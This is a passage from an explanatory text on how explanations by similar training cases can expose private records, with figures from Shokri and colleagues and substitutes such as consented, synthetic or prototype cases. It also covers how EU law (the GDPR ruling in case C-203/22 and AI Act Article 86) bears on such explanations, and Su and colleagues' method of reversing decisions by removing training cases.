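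A man who knows his colleague's age, income and address could type them into the bank's online form. If the first similar case matches all three and is labeled "defaulted", he learns that she was a customer and didn't repay a loan.

Shokri and colleagues measured how often this happens when the cases come from influence functions. They asked for an explanation of each training record and checked whether that record appeared among the most influential ones. They used simple linear classifiers trained on about 2,000 records each. For the photographs, the classifiers took hidden states from a large image network as input. The table gives the percentage of training records that appeared in their own explanations.

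| Training data | 1 case shown | 5 cases shown | 10 cases shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census records | 10 | 21 | 28 |
| Hospital patients | 33 | 63 | 75 |
| Photographs of dogs and fish | 16 | 24 | 28 |

A search over hidden states should do worse on this test than influence functions did, because a stored photograph has a distance of zero from itself. If the case base contains the queried photograph, the search always returns it first, so the figure would be 100% even with one case shown. Filtering out exact copies would help only a little, since a second photograph of the same lesion would probably still appear.

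Records that differ from most of the data were often more exposed. Birds made up 0.6% of the dog and fish photographs, and with five cases shown, 84% of them appeared in their own explanations. So did all the hospital patients under ten years old, though each run had only about four. There were exceptions, such as Black people in the census data, who were less exposed than average (16% against 21%). Shokri and colleagues call these findings preliminary. There is a different reason to expect a similar pattern in a neighbour search. A patient with a rare condition has few close neighbours, so her record is the closest match for a wide range of unusual photographs.

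Repeated queries can expose much more. With influence functions, random queries soon stop producing new records, because a few unusual records, often mislabelled, dominate most explanations. Shokri and colleagues showed that someone who chooses each query based on earlier results can recover almost all of a dataset with many features, and large parts of one with few. A neighbour search returns different cases for different inputs, so even ordinary use reveals a lot. A doctor who examines 40 lesions a day and sees three cases for each could see all 16,691 photographs in 140 working days if none appeared twice.

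Hiding the cases reduces the leak but doesn't eliminate it. *SoK* (2026), a survey of privacy attacks through explanations, describes how explanations that show no records can still reveal membership, for example by indicating how far an input lies from the decision boundary. Showing only the distance to the nearest case would have the same weakness, since a distance of zero means that the record is in the store.

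### Changing the case base to protect people

Su and colleagues, citing Dodge, say that explanation by training examples is impossible when the training data is private. A developer can show something else instead, but each substitute has a drawback and changes what the cases can truthfully be said to explain.

The simplest substitute is a case base of public records, or of patients who agreed to let others see their photographs. Because these records come from outside the training data, the model can represent them as similar to the new case without having learned from them. There will also be fewer of them, so the nearest will usually be farther away, and the model's scores for it may differ more from those for the new photograph. Volunteers may also include few people with rare or embarrassing conditions. In a neighbour classifier, the explanation stays faithful only if the consented cases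 are also the ones that vote, and having fewer voting cases may make the classifier less accurate.

Altering the records keeps more of them but can remove the feature that drove the prediction. If the clinic whose classifier relies on rulers crops its stored photographs to show only the lesion, the result depends on which hidden states the search uses. With the original hidden states, the doctor sees melanomas without rulers and cannot spot the real cue. If the developers recompute the hidden states after cropping, the ruler entry of case A falls from 1 to 0, and case A's distance from the new photograph rises from 0.20 to 1.02. Case A is then slightly farther away than case C, the harmless mole, so the search may return different cases. At the bank, deleting only the names would not have stopped the man with the online form. Rounding incomes and ages makes it harder to recognise a colleague,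 but also makes it harder for an applicant to judge whether the comparison is fair.

Synthetic cases, which a generative model produces to resemble real ones, are not records of real people, although a generator can sometimes closely reproduce its training data. The classifier may well give a synthetic lesion nearly the same hidden state as the new photograph. However, no pathologist has examined the synthetic lesion, so its "melanoma" label is only another model's output. The synthetic case can illustrate what the classifier responds to, but it is not evidence of what the patient has.

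Prototypes limit the exposure to a few records, whose owners the clinic could ask for permission. Everyone sees the same few cases, so repeated queries reveal nothing new. However, prototypes match each patient less closely, and the explanation is faithful only if they determine the prediction. The clinic may also still have to show real people's records. One version of the wrapper box assigns each text to the nearest cluster centre. Su and colleagues note that this centre is a point among the hidden states, not a text, so the system has to explain it with the training examples around it.

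Differential privacy mathematically guarantees that any one record has little effect on a system's output, so it cannot protect a record that the system displays. If explanations must show real cases, the remaining protection is to restrict who can see them and how many searches each person can run.

### What EU law requires

The leading EU judgment on explaining automated decisions concerns a customer, known as CK, who was refused a phone contract costing €10 a month. The mobile operator, in Austria, refused her because an automated assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet had found her credit standing insufficient. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. According to the judgment on BAILII, a free legal database, the company told CK that it had given certain social and demographic data equal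 weight. It also gave her a score that indicated very good credit, which did little to explain the refusal.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (2025) states in *Automated credit assessment*, its press release on case C-203/22, that a company must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which of their personal data it used, and how. It may be appropriate to tell them how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because that is neither a concise nor an intelligible explanation.

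National courts have started to apply this. PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions* reports that in May 2025 the Austrian Federal Administrative Court gave a credit agency four weeks to properly explain its scoring.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a second right. The current text, in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, requires the organisation that used an AI system to give people, on request, "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions based on the output of most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide such a right.

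Annex III includes credit scoring and recruitment. *Digital omnibus on AI*, a summary by the law firm COBALT, places AI in medical devices under Annex I, so Article 86 probably doesn't apply to the skin classifier. The GDPR right may not apply either if a doctor makes the diagnosis herself and doesn't simply adopt the classifier's.

Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. An amending regulation of July 2026, the Digital Omnibus, postponed many duties for high-risk systems. *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, notes that the amendment left the general date unchanged except for provisions with their own dates. The regulation's text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, postpones Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the postponement does not list it.

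The right to an explanation under Article 86 may have little force before December 2027. The postponed sections include the rules that classify a system as high-risk, so a bank could argue that it has no high-risk system yet. The amended Act applies to high-risk systems already in use before the postponed date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Such systems have a separate deadline of 2030 if they are intended for public authorities. A bank that keeps its 2025 scoring model unchanged might therefore never have to give an explanation under Article 86, though the GDPR would still require one if the decision was automated. These conclusions are inferred from the wording and are not settled law.

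### Whether similar cases would satisfy the duty

The Austrian court did not ask about explanation by similar cases, so the Court's test has to be applied to it. A twin-system that shows only neighbours would probably fail that test. The procedure actually applied was a calculation with the network's weights, and showing a new applicant three past applicants who defaulted doesn't explain which of her data the bank used or how. A letter saying that the bank refused her because of those three people would also be untrue. An unsound explanation of the kind Dodge objects to could then become a legal problem for the bank.

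A neighbour classifier comes closer, because the bank could truthfully write that it compared her application with past ones, that the five most similar decided the outcome, and that four of those five applicants had defaulted. But she still would not know how her income and address made those five the most similar, since the network that computes the hidden states remains unexplained. A neighbour vote on the original data, reported with each feature's contribution to the distances, would be more likely to suffice.

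The Court's suggestion about different data also favours explanations that change the rejected applicant's own data over those that show her a similar case. The nearest accepted applicant might have earned €300 a month more, but might also have been older and lived elsewhere, so the comparison doesn't show that an extra €300 alone would have been enough. The bank can find out by changing the income in the rejected application and running the model again. This works with any model and doesn't reveal anyone else's record to her.

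BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that the judgment's standard should also apply to Article 86. BEUC, which represents European consumer organisations, wants explanations that allow people to recognise a possible breach of the law and complain about it. On that view, similar cases could usefully supplement an explanation. If a rejected applicant sees that the bank accepted people much like her, she has a reason to suspect discrimination that a list of her own data would not give her.

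A person challenging a decision is unlikely to see the records of similar cases. In CK's case, a court-appointed expert wanted the company to list the scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that the explanation could be checked. The Austrian court asked whether the company could disclose other people's data in pseudonymised form, or only to a court. The Court of Justice ruled that a company which believes the information contains other people's protected data must give it to the supervisory authority or court, which then weighs the competing rights and decides how much the person may see. The judgment therefore lets a decision be checked against other people's records, but it gives companies no general permission to print those records in refusal letters.

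### Removing cases to reverse a decision

An applicant who learns which cases counted against her can ask whether the decision would change without them. Su and colleagues had this use in mind when they looked for training cases whose removal changes a wrapper box's decision.

For the neighbour vote, their method takes the training cases whose label matches the decision and removes them in batches, nearest first, until the vote changes. It then tries to make the removed set smaller. The table compares this with similar searches for the other wrapper boxes and with two methods by Yang and colleagues for logistic regression. The medians cover only the decisions that each method reversed.

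| Classifier and method | ToxiGen, decisions reversed (%) | ToxiGen, median cases removed | e-SNLI, decisions reversed (%) | e-SNLI, median cases removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour vote | 100 | 211 | 100 | 77.5 |
| Nearest cluster centre | 100 | 6,377 | 100 | 140,523 |
| Decision tree | 12.02 | 24 | 3.23 | 89 |
| Logistic regression, fast method | 27.13 | 51 | 0.39 | 76,446.5 |
| Logistic regression, slow method | 26.49 | 33 | 0.11 | 2 |

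The perfect score for the neighbour vote follows from how voting works. With two labels and five votes, the decision changes once three of the five nearest remaining cases have the other label. Removing enough supporting cases always brings that about, provided that the store contains at least three opposing ones. If $r$ supporting cases are closer than the third-nearest opposing case, the smallest number to remove is

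$$r - 2$$

The lesion's neighbours, from nearest to farthest, are a mole, a melanoma, a mole, a melanoma and a melanoma. If the sixth is a mole, then $r = 3$ and removing one melanoma reverses the decision. If 100 more melanomas come before the next mole, then $r = 103$ and reversing the decision requires removing 101 melanomas.

The comparison with logistic regression is less impressive than it looks. One reason is the mismatch with e-SNLI's three labels. Another is that ToxiGen's labels are uneven, and Yang and colleagues' methods had already found sets for only 11% to 12% of inputs on another dataset with very uneven labels.

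In a twin-system, the same procedure would change only the cases shown, because the predictor doesn't use the case base. An applicant who proves that a displayed record is wrong has therefore found a fault in the explanation, but not necessarily in the decision.

Even for a neighbour classifier, the test covers only part of a case's influence. Su and colleagues acknowledge that they kept the hidden states fixed, although the network had learned them from all the training data, including the cases they removed. Without those cases, the network might have learned different hidden states, and other neighbours might have voted. The test therefore shows what would happen if certain records had no vote, but not what would have happened if nobody had collected them. This limitation does not apply if the network learned from entirely different data, as in the system that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues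 trained on computer-generated images. Su and colleagues add that a different model or training method might also change a decision, and that users would find such choices harder to contest.

A set of 211 cases is also a weak basis for a complaint. The applicant would need a reason to exclude each record, such as a wrong label or unlawful collection, and it would not be enough that removing the record would help her. She would also have to inspect 211 other people's records, which the Court's ruling might allow only a judge or a data protection authority to see.

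She has a better chance when the vote is close. If three of five neighbours are labelled as defaulters and one of those labels is wrong, correcting it reverses the decision. The bank could tell her how the vote split without revealing who the neighbours were, and an authority could check the labels for her. If the error is in her own data, the bank only has to correct it and run the model again.
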